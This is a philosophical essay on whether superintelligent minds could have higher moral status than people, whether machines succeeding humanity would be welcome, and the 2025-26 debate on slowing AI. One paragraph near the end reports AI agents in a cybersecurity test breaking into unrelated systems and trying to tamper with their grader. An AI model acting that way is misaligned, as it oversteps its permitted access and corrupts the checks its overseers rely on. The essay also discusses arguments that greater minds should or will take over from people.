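In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that a being has interests if it can suffer or feel enjoyment, so a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked down the road. He holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, so pains of the same strength and duration matter equally, whoever feels them. Singer compared denying animals this equal consideration to racism and called it "speciesism", a word the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970.

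On Singer's view, greater intelligence would not make a being's headache count for more. A superintelligence that felt nothing would have no interests to consider, although whether a machine can have experiences is as disputed as whether it can understand. Singer still thinks it is usually worse to kill someone who has plans for the future. But he also points out that understanding can reduce suffering. A prisoner of war may believe his captors when they promise not to harm him, while a captured wild animal cannot know that it is safe.

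Immanuel Kant based moral status on rational agency, the ability to act on principles that one has reason to accept. In his *Groundwork* (1785), he said that things have a price and can be replaced by something else, but rational beings have dignity, which has no equivalent. Rational agency requires some intelligence but not brilliance, since someone who is bad at mathematics can still keep a promise she would like to break.

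In a private note from the 1760s, Kant admitted that he had once despised ordinary people for their ignorance, and he credited Jean-Jacques Rousseau with correcting him. His mature theory covers rational beings in general, not only humans, so a superintelligent machine that could recognise moral duties would be our equal. Reasoning faster would not give it higher dignity, just as Newton's intelligence gave him none. However, Kant's account does not protect people with radical cognitive disabilities. He thought we should be kind to animals mainly because cruelty to them might make us cruel to people, and it is hard to see what else his theory could offer a person who lacks rational agency.

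Many people believe that being human is enough for full moral status. This view protects every person regardless of ability, and a superintelligence could not change that, since its existence would make nobody less human. The view is more plausible if being human is sufficient for full moral status but not necessary. If it were necessary, it would be permissible to kill an intelligent alien for its organs, even if the alien begged for its life. McMahan adds that if genetic engineers changed someone's descendants enough, we might have to ask a biologist which species they belonged to before we knew how to treat them.

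That version still needs an explanation of why species membership matters. One explanation is that humans belong to a kind whose typical members can reason, so humans who cannot reason are included too. But if scientists gave most chimpanzees human-level minds, the remaining chimpanzees would also belong to a kind whose typical members can reason. They would then gain full moral status, although they themselves had not changed.

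Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that relationships such as being someone's child help give a person moral standing. Relationships do create duties, and a parent has a reason not to harm her child that a stranger doesn't have. But a person's moral status gives everyone, including strangers, a reason not to harm her, and someone with no living relatives is no less protected against murder. If status did depend on relationships, intelligence would again matter little. A machine that had worked with a family for years might have a stronger claim on them than a far more intelligent one they had never met.

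### Could anything have a higher status than people?

None of these grounds is intelligence itself, but rational agency is close enough that the same worry applies. If people are worth more than animals because they can reason, a being that reasons far better than we do might be worth more than people.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects the idea that human worth depends on being the most intelligent. He treats personhood as a threshold that a being reaches when it can reason about what to do and take part in holding itself and others accountable. Beyond that point, he thinks improving these abilities would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". If someone can understand reasons, we should reason with her instead of just manipulating her. Buchanan does not see how understanding reasons even better would call for a comparable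 change in how we treat her.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that there may be more than one threshold for moral status. A language school might use a test to place students in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish. Small differences in score don't affect which class a student joins, but large ones do. Similarly, the differences between people might be too small to affect moral status, although a difference far outside the human range could. The equality of all existing people therefore doesn't rule out a being with higher moral status.

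McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than our minds exceed those of the most intelligent animals. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that killing one innocent person would be permissible if it were the only way to save about 1,000 others from murder. He then suggests how these numbers might change.

| Innocent victim | Others who would be saved | Number needed to justify the killing |
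|---|---|---|
| One person | People | About 1,000 |
| One person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | People | Perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000 |

On these figures, a supra-person would count for at most about twice as much as a person, a small difference for such a large gap in ability. McMahan's numbers are only illustrations of what a higher status would mean in practice. Part of the difference would also come from welfare, because he assumes supra-persons live longer and are capable of greater well-being.

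McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing our present abilities would not create a higher status. He thinks an entirely new ability might, and compares this to how the capacity to act on reasons emerged from simpler abilities in our animal ancestors. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people only believe they have, or might experience another being's thoughts and feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. The second ability could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

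The second example is easier to imagine, but it doesn't clearly establish higher status. A doctor who could feel her patients' pain might treat them better, and we might admire her for it, but it would not obviously be worse to kill her than to kill another doctor. Buchanan also distinguishes being more morally admirable from having higher status.

Agar thinks there is a reason we struggle to describe what would qualify a being for higher status. If it is a way of reasoning that we cannot perform, we cannot fully understand it either. Understanding a difficult proof, for example, requires being able to reproduce its main steps. He recommends deferring to sincere beings with greater abilities, as he does in mathematics when he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 although it still seems absurd to him.

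But anyone can follow a short proof that 0.999… equals 1, and mathematicians gain nothing if we believe it. Beings who claimed that their lives mattered more than ours would have an obvious interest in the answer, and they could be biased even if they were sincere. Humans have an interest in the opposite answer. McMahan says that the idea of a single threshold, with every human above it and every animal below, "seems too congenial to be true".

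Agar also argues from the levels of moral status we already recognize. Rocks have none, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Since mental abilities could keep increasing without limit, he thinks it unlikely that there are no further levels. This is weak evidence. The law distinguishes infants, older children and adults, but that doesn't mean it should add a category with extra rights for exceptionally wise adults.

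Buchanan's strongest reply to such proposals is that if status keeps rising with ability, some people outrank others, and if there is a second threshold, its defenders should be able to say where it lies. The lower threshold is not entirely clear either. David DeGrazia, who thinks genetic enhancement could produce beings above persons, doubts in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* that there is a meaningful break between the least mature persons and the most intelligent non-persons. His doubt makes it harder to demand precision only from those who believe in a higher status, but it isn't evidence that such a status exists.

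### Would people lose their protection?

If some machine did have a higher status than people, whether this made people's position worse would depend on why it is wrong to sacrifice them. Agar considers two explanations. People may be protected from being sacrificed because they can reason about what to do, in which case they would keep this protection whatever else came into existence. Or they may be protected because no being involved has a higher status, in which case the arrival of a being with higher status would weaken their protection even though they had not changed.

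Agar prefers the second explanation. He notes that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and infers that beings of higher status are generally allowed to sacrifice those of lower status for large benefits. Superior beings might then be entitled to use people in medical experiments, even if they treated everyone as morality required. This is one of his reasons for thinking that nobody should create such beings.

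But Agar's examples don't support one explanation over the other. Carrots and monkeys rank below those who benefit, but they also lack the kind of rational agency that Buchanan thinks protects people. Agar's argument also assumes that painful experiments on monkeys are permissible, which Singer and many others dispute. If these experiments are wrong, higher status may not entitle a being to do such things.

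The idea that our protection depends on being at the top also implies that we would lose it if a higher being existed. Medieval Christians ranked angels above people, but they did not conclude that it would be acceptable to kill a person for an angel's benefit, and their view was consistent.

Agar expects that people would get little in return for any sacrifices, just as doctors would treat human patients with Parkinson's disease before treating the monkeys that helped to produce the therapy. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) accepts that higher status is possible but disputes Agar's conclusion that creating it would be wrong. Ingmar Persson, in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), objects that the argument favours ordinary people. This is a serious problem for Agar, because if superior beings did matter more, an impartial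 judgement would have to give their benefits more weight than our losses.

Some philosophers have argued that greatly enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than people because they would be less vulnerable. A being that could easily repair itself might need less protection from injury, but it would not matter less for that reason. A healthy adult needs less help than a baby, but few people would say that killing the adult is less wrong.

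### Dignity without a ranking

Religious traditions offer an account of human worth that doesn't depend on being the best at anything. According to Genesis, God created humans in his own image, and many Jews and Christians take this to mean that every person has equal worth. *Dignitas Infinita*, a Vatican declaration from 2024, distinguishes the dignity people have simply by existing from the dignity of their behaviour or living conditions. Someone may act disgracefully or live in degrading poverty without losing the first kind. The declaration rejects the view that only those who can reason have dignity, because that would exclude some people with mental disabilities.

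If human dignity is a gift from God, a more intelligent machine would not threaten it, any more than a more intelligent neighbour does. This view will not persuade someone who doesn't believe in God, and it leaves open what people would owe to a machine that could suffer. Such a machine could have moral status even if it lacked the dignity that religious believers attribute to humans.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by saying that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Its drafters disagreed about whether rights came from God or nature, and they left both out of this article. The article also says that people have reason and conscience, but the declaration doesn't make anyone's rights depend on how much of either they have. Many humanists similarly treat equal dignity as a commitment about how people should live together, rather than something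 people earn through their abilities.

Critics can fairly say that a commitment to human dignity needs a reason, particularly if it covers all humans and no animals. Singer's principle avoids this difficulty because it explains why pain matters and applies to any being that can feel it. Dignity better explains why we may not kill one person to give her organs to five others, even if that would reduce suffering overall. Someone could combine the two by giving weight to all suffering while refusing to treat any person as mere material, and neither commitment depends on who is most intelligent.

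But equal dignity doesn't settle how to share scarce resources. A hospital with one dose of a drug may give it to a patient who would gain 40 years rather than one who would gain a week, without denying that they are equals. This suggests that new minds could also have greater claims than people if they would gain more from the same resources.

### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines with experiences or interests that matter morally. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient if it has superhuman moral status, meaning that its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. These terms replace "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for an imaginary being that gains more from other people's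 sacrifices than they lose.

One way to compare the two, which follows Shelly Kagan's view that status acts as a multiplier, is

strength of claim = gain in well-being × weight given to moral status

The table gives invented numbers for what might happen if each being received the same amount of some resource.

| Being | Gain in well-being | Weight from moral status | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
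| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More intelligent machine with the same needs and status | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Super-beneficiary | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Super-patient | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Superintelligence without moral status | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intelligence does not appear in the formula, so it could affect a being's claim only by changing how much the being gains or what status it has. Buchanan's threshold would rule out the super-patient, at least if its higher status came from better reasoning, but not the super-beneficiary.

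Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways of creating super-beneficiaries, and most don't require superhuman intelligence. A digital mind might need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. A machine might also run so fast that it experienced thousands of years in one calendar year.

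Another possibility is a mind that feels more pleasure. People evolved to feel intense pain partly because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains, or one that never got bored of its pleasures. Such a mind might be no better at mathematics than we are.

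If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could make a mind permanently well off by giving it a single wish, that somebody press a red button at least once, and then pressing the button. Some philosophers would exclude a wish like that as unreasonable. Others think a good life consists of things such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. On their view, intelligence would contribute more directly to well-being, because a more capable mind could know and achieve more.

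The human brain may not be the most efficient size for a mind either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. A designer who wanted to produce awareness or well-being could leave out such parts. Natural selection did not favour well-being for its own sake, so there is no reason to expect the brain to produce the most well-being for its size.

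Digital minds could also together have greater claims than people by being more numerous. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse this with each digital mind having a stronger claim. A billion minds like ours would together have more at stake than one person, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary because there were so many. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo also uses the enormous number of nonhumans, including possible future AI systems, to question whether human interests should always come first. His argument doesn't require any one of them to matter more than a person.

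How soon any of this might matter is uncertain. In a 2025 survey, experts assumed that someone would create the first digital mind by 2040. Most doubted that digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years.

Simple utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible, would require people to give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity died out. Many other moral theories would not, because they allow people to keep what is theirs or forbid others to take it. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that even ordinary principles of fairness could cause problems. For example, if a government pays every citizen the same basic income, and digital minds that can copy themselves in minutes qualify, each payment could soon fall below what a person needs to live on.

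Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would receive 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting it. People could also do well if digital minds make the world vastly richer, as Shulman and Bostrom expect. If total wealth grew a million-fold, a share of 0.01 per cent would be 100 times as much as everyone has today. The harder problem would be keeping to the agreement, since the digital minds could outnumber people and think much faster.

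## Should people try to create minds greater than their own?

Even if greater minds are possible and their arrival would not lower anyone's moral status, it doesn't follow that people should create them. Biologists can make some viruses more contagious, but that ability alone is not a reason to do it.

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, makes a similar move in *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk. He suggests that AI is an inevitable stage in the history of the universe and concludes that people should embrace it. But people don't have to embrace something just because it is inevitable; they are free to regret ageing, for example.

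An argument that people should surpass the human brain because it can be surpassed needs a premise about what is valuable. An argument for stopping at the human brain needs one too, because the fact that evolution gave us our nature doesn't show that we ought to keep it. Which premise is needed depends on what someone proposes to create.

| Project | What happens to people | What its defenders must believe |
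|---|---|---|
| Enhancing people | They become more capable | A more capable life can be better for the person living it |
| Building tools that people direct | They stay as they are and keep making the decisions | The tools will do more good than harm |
| Creating successors | Machines take over from them | A future run by greater minds can be good even if people no longer control it, or no longer exist |

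A person could want to improve her own memory and still object to creating successors to humans. One project can also turn into another, since a tool that does all research better than people might be impossible for them to direct, whatever its makers intended.

### Becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He defines a posthuman as a being whose health, thinking or emotional life goes far beyond what any human today could reach without new technology.

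Part of Bostrom's evidence is that people already want more of these capacities, including those who have the most. In one survey, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When the researchers asked whether it would be worth giving up alcohol, smoking and stress to get there, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a chance to show that they have accepted death, and the second as a practical choice.

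This supports longer life better than it supports greater intelligence. For intelligence, he relies mostly on his own impression that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as others. He admits that their eagerness may have made them so able. He also accepts that wanting something doesn't make it desirable.

Bostrom then compares people to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably contains something of great value. Posthumans could have many thoughts and feelings that we can't, so it would be surprising if all the best ways to live were already open to us. By the same reasoning, some of the worst ways to live probably lie outside the valley too. The analogy is a good reason to let a few people try changes they can reverse, but a weaker reason to change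 everyone.

### Human nature and Factor X

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, thinks people should respect the particular nature they were born with. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his remark that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom answers that being natural is not enough to make something worth keeping, since nature also gave us cancer, malaria, dementia and a capacity for torture and genocide.

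Kass has a stronger argument about where the desire to control our own nature leads. He expects people to end up sedated and without deep loves or longings, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, with man reduced to "a contented cow". Bostrom replies that most of Huxley's characters are less capable than we are because their rulers engineered them that way, and that the remedy is to let individuals choose for themselves. This reply works better against the novel than against Kass, because people could freely choose contentment, one pill at a time, without any rulers to resist. But Kass's worry then applies to technologies that make people content, and gives people little reason not to want to understand mathematics better.

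In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on something essential that all humans share, which he calls Factor X. He identifies it with the way reason, language and other qualities combine in a human being, rather than with any one of them. He fears that if engineers changed that combination in some people, the basis for treating everyone as equals might disappear.

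Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to non-white people and to men without property, without taking it from anyone else. He sees no reason why these societies couldn't include posthumans too. This is a good answer to worries about recognition but a weaker one to worries about power, because those groups gained rights without gaining the ability to overpower everybody else. Bostrom adds that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest tenth, yet they don't. But posthumans, unlike tall people, might have a shared interest in enslaving others.

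Bostrom's defence of enhancement also doesn't extend to every greater mind. If a single new being could take over the planet, he thinks its creator would have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

### What an enhanced person might lose

Agar, who opposes creating beings of higher moral status, also argues that radical enhancement would be bad for the people who underwent it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate improvements but holds that what is valuable for members of one species may have no value for members of another. For example, a runner values finishing a marathon because it is hard for a body like hers, even though a car can cover the distance in half an hour. If she could run it in ten minutes without getting tired, finishing would no longer mean much.

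Friendships could suffer in the same way. Bostrom imagines how becoming posthuman might feel. At an early stage, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends with more serious interests. He presents this as an improvement, but the old friends might not see it that way.

Bostrom's best reply is that everyone has already been through something similar. Small children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and growing up costs them some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. Yet we would think it a misfortune if a child never grew up. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argues, we would feel the same about anyone who didn't.

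Agar could answer that children are surrounded by adults who can vouch for adulthood, but nobody can vouch for posthuman life. Even the first posthumans' testimony wouldn't settle the matter, because the change might have altered their values. New members of a cult may say they have never been happier, and their testimony is doubtful for the same reason. Bostrom's conditions for preserving a person's identity would help. The change should be gradual and freely chosen at each step, and the person should keep her memories, her old abilities and many of her relationships. She could then stop as soon as she began to lose something she cared about, although she might no longer notice the loss.

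Agar's argument is a good reason to hesitate before changing oneself radically. It is a weaker argument against building machines, because a machine that was intelligent from the start would have no human life to lose, and its builders could continue human activities such as running marathons. But a superior machine can apparently take away the point of an activity without changing the people who do it, as when Lee Sedol gave up professional Go.

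### Would succession by machines be welcome?

Moravec, the roboticist who described the paradox about perception and reasoning, was untroubled by the idea of machines replacing humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future machines as humanity's offspring. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". He also thought some people might join the machines by transferring their minds into them.

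The comparison with children makes succession sound gentler than it might be. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, while people might have gone on indefinitely if nobody had built the machines. It also matters how people disappear. Nobody would be wronged if people chose to have fewer children over several centuries, but machines that took the land and energy people needed to live would be acting like invaders.

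Sutton goes further and argues that succession is inevitable. In an interview with Patel he gives four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or people augmented with AI will take over. Patel accepts every step, but the lack of a world government is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1987, even without a world government, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Restraining AI would be much harder, because a country that cheated could gain far more.

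Even if the prediction is right, Sutton needs a further reason to welcome succession. He takes what he calls "the point of view of the universe" and sees four great stages, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life to designed minds. He thinks people should be proud to bring about the last stage. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. According to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", although he allows in the interview that succession could turn out badly.

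Patel replies that dissatisfaction with the present isn't enough. A Russian in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed. He says calling the machines our descendants doesn't help either, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He suggests giving AI good values, much as parents teach children to be honest without planning their careers.

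Sutton partly agrees and adds that change should be voluntary. The principle is attractive but fits badly with the rest of his view. A person can refuse an enhancement, but succession would happen to everyone, including people who had refused it.

### Williams's well-meaning aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death, that the universe has no point of view. People's activities are therefore neither important nor unimportant to it, though they are important to us. If he is right, Sutton's four stages are only a history, and any pride in the last one has to come from human values.

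Williams also rejects the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are. We do this out of loyalty to our own kind, which doesn't require believing that humans matter more to the universe. Williams regards this loyalty as an ethical idea that people already live by, though they rarely have to state it because no other species on Earth can dispute it.

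To reveal it, he imagines the arrival of aliens who can. They are intelligent, reasonable and benevolent, and they know much more than we do about running peaceful societies. In their experience, a species that insists too much on its own identity causes conflict. So they propose to remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities painlessly. Some people collaborate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

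Williams then considers a harder case, in which the aliens conclude, after careful and fair-minded study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A person who trusts only impartial principles might have to agree with them. If she felt reluctant, she couldn't be sure that this wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

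Peter Singer, whose attack on speciesism was Williams's main target, replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. He has a point, because once the aliens can argue back, loyalty to humanity looks much more like loyalty to a nation or a race. Williams accepts that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence.

People could also justify resisting without appealing to their species. A principle that nobody may kill or remould unwilling persons for the general good would protect humans and aliens from each other. The thought experiment is therefore most awkward for those who think that only total welfare matters, who are also the people most likely to welcome successors happier than we are.

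Building greater minds would be a choice, unlike the arrival of Williams's aliens, so refusal is easier to justify. Once the aliens exist, a fair person has to consider their interests. A machine that nobody has built has no interests, so declining to build it wrongs no one. But loyalty to humanity doesn't require people to stop at their own level. Someone might build a greater mind because she wants it to cure human diseases, though Williams's argument gives her a reason to ask whether it would be on humanity's side.

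### Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Williams simply supposes that his aliens are benevolent. Anyone who expects superintelligent machines to be benevolent needs an argument. A common one is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is right and do it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, contradicts this. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand that people object to being used as raw material, but this wouldn't change its goal.

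A simple model of choice shows why the thesis is plausible. An agent considers each action, a, and picks the one with the highest value of

Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability that a leads to outcome o, and u(o) is how much the agent wants that outcome. Suppose a chess program gives a win the value 1 and a loss −1, and ignores draws. A move with a 70 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one with a 40 per cent chance is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the program plays the first. If a programmer swaps the two values, the same program tries to lose, and it plays the second. Its knowledge of chess hasn't changed. Better predictions improve p, but nothing in the formula makes them improve u.

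Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, can reply that the formula leaves out reasoning about goals. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and many people agree. If goals can be irrational, a mind that reasons better than we do might notice and correct mistakes in its own goals. It might also discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones.

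But a mind could discover a moral truth without caring much about it. Many people know they ought to give more to charity and don't. Some moral realists hold that a moral belief always brings some motive to act on it, but a weak motive can lose to a stronger one. Even if a mind with terrible goals isn't fully rational, as a realist could insist, it could still be extremely good at getting what it wants, which is roughly what intelligence means here.

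Among people, too, intelligence and good character seem largely independent. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found no consistent link between general mental ability and psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative traits. Machines have provided more direct evidence that a skilled agent may not respect the limits it is given. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that they attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to get into the program grading them.

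The thesis is only that clever minds with bad goals are possible, so it doesn't show that they are likely. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train them further to be helpful, so their goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals. But then any good values come from this training, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee them.

Moral realism might not be much comfort even if it is true, because Williams's aliens could have the right values and still decide that the universe would be better without us. Sutton can't easily rely on moral realism either, since he asks Patel whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. If there aren't, it matters a great deal whose values the successors have.

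### The public argument

Since 2025 public figures and AI companies have argued about these questions, mostly in terms of safety.

| Document | What it asks for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Lack of control and consent |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development | Lack of any means to control the pace |
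| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Slower progress, outside evaluators and coordination between companies and countries | Pace |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", November 2026 | Laws that set minimum standards for AI companies | Careless development |

The non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on 22 October 2025 and later reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter (Future of Life Institute). The institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also describes an American poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll found that 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development, and the institute's president concludes that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race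 to superintelligence. That conclusion goes beyond the poll, because someone can want regulation and also want their country to develop superintelligence first.

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies that would have to slow down. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted governments to have the option to slow AI development later, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

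By September, Amodei wanted to use that option, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, although "progress will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he does not object to greater minds as such.

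If he is right about the diseases, some of the people who die during a delay could have been saved. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so a two-year delay would lose 20 million. Suppose also that a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive today. The delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. This is why someone who longs for the benefits might still want to wait, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible would not.

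Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His remark lends some support to Sutton's doubts about whether humanity can decide anything together. The article also points out that a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be hard to enforce. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions.

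In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy of racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. They disagree about whether careful companies can control a greater mind, but neither says in these essays that building a controllable one would be wrong.

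A few of the Statement's supporters come closer to saying so. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" as well as unnecessary, though he too means machines that nobody knows how to control. Like several other signatories whom Hardin quotes, he would rather have tools that cure diseases. AlphaFold suggests that specialised systems can provide some of these benefits, but nobody knows whether they could provide them all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the Statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply asks for adequate safety measures, but a signatory writing in Asia Times reads it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause.

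The wording allows both readings because it sets two conditions, safety and public support. Researchers might one day establish safety, which is Russell's concern, but people could withhold their support for any reason, including Kass's respect for human nature or Williams's loyalty to the species. If most people never agreed, the ban would last for ever, even if every scientist considered superintelligence safe.
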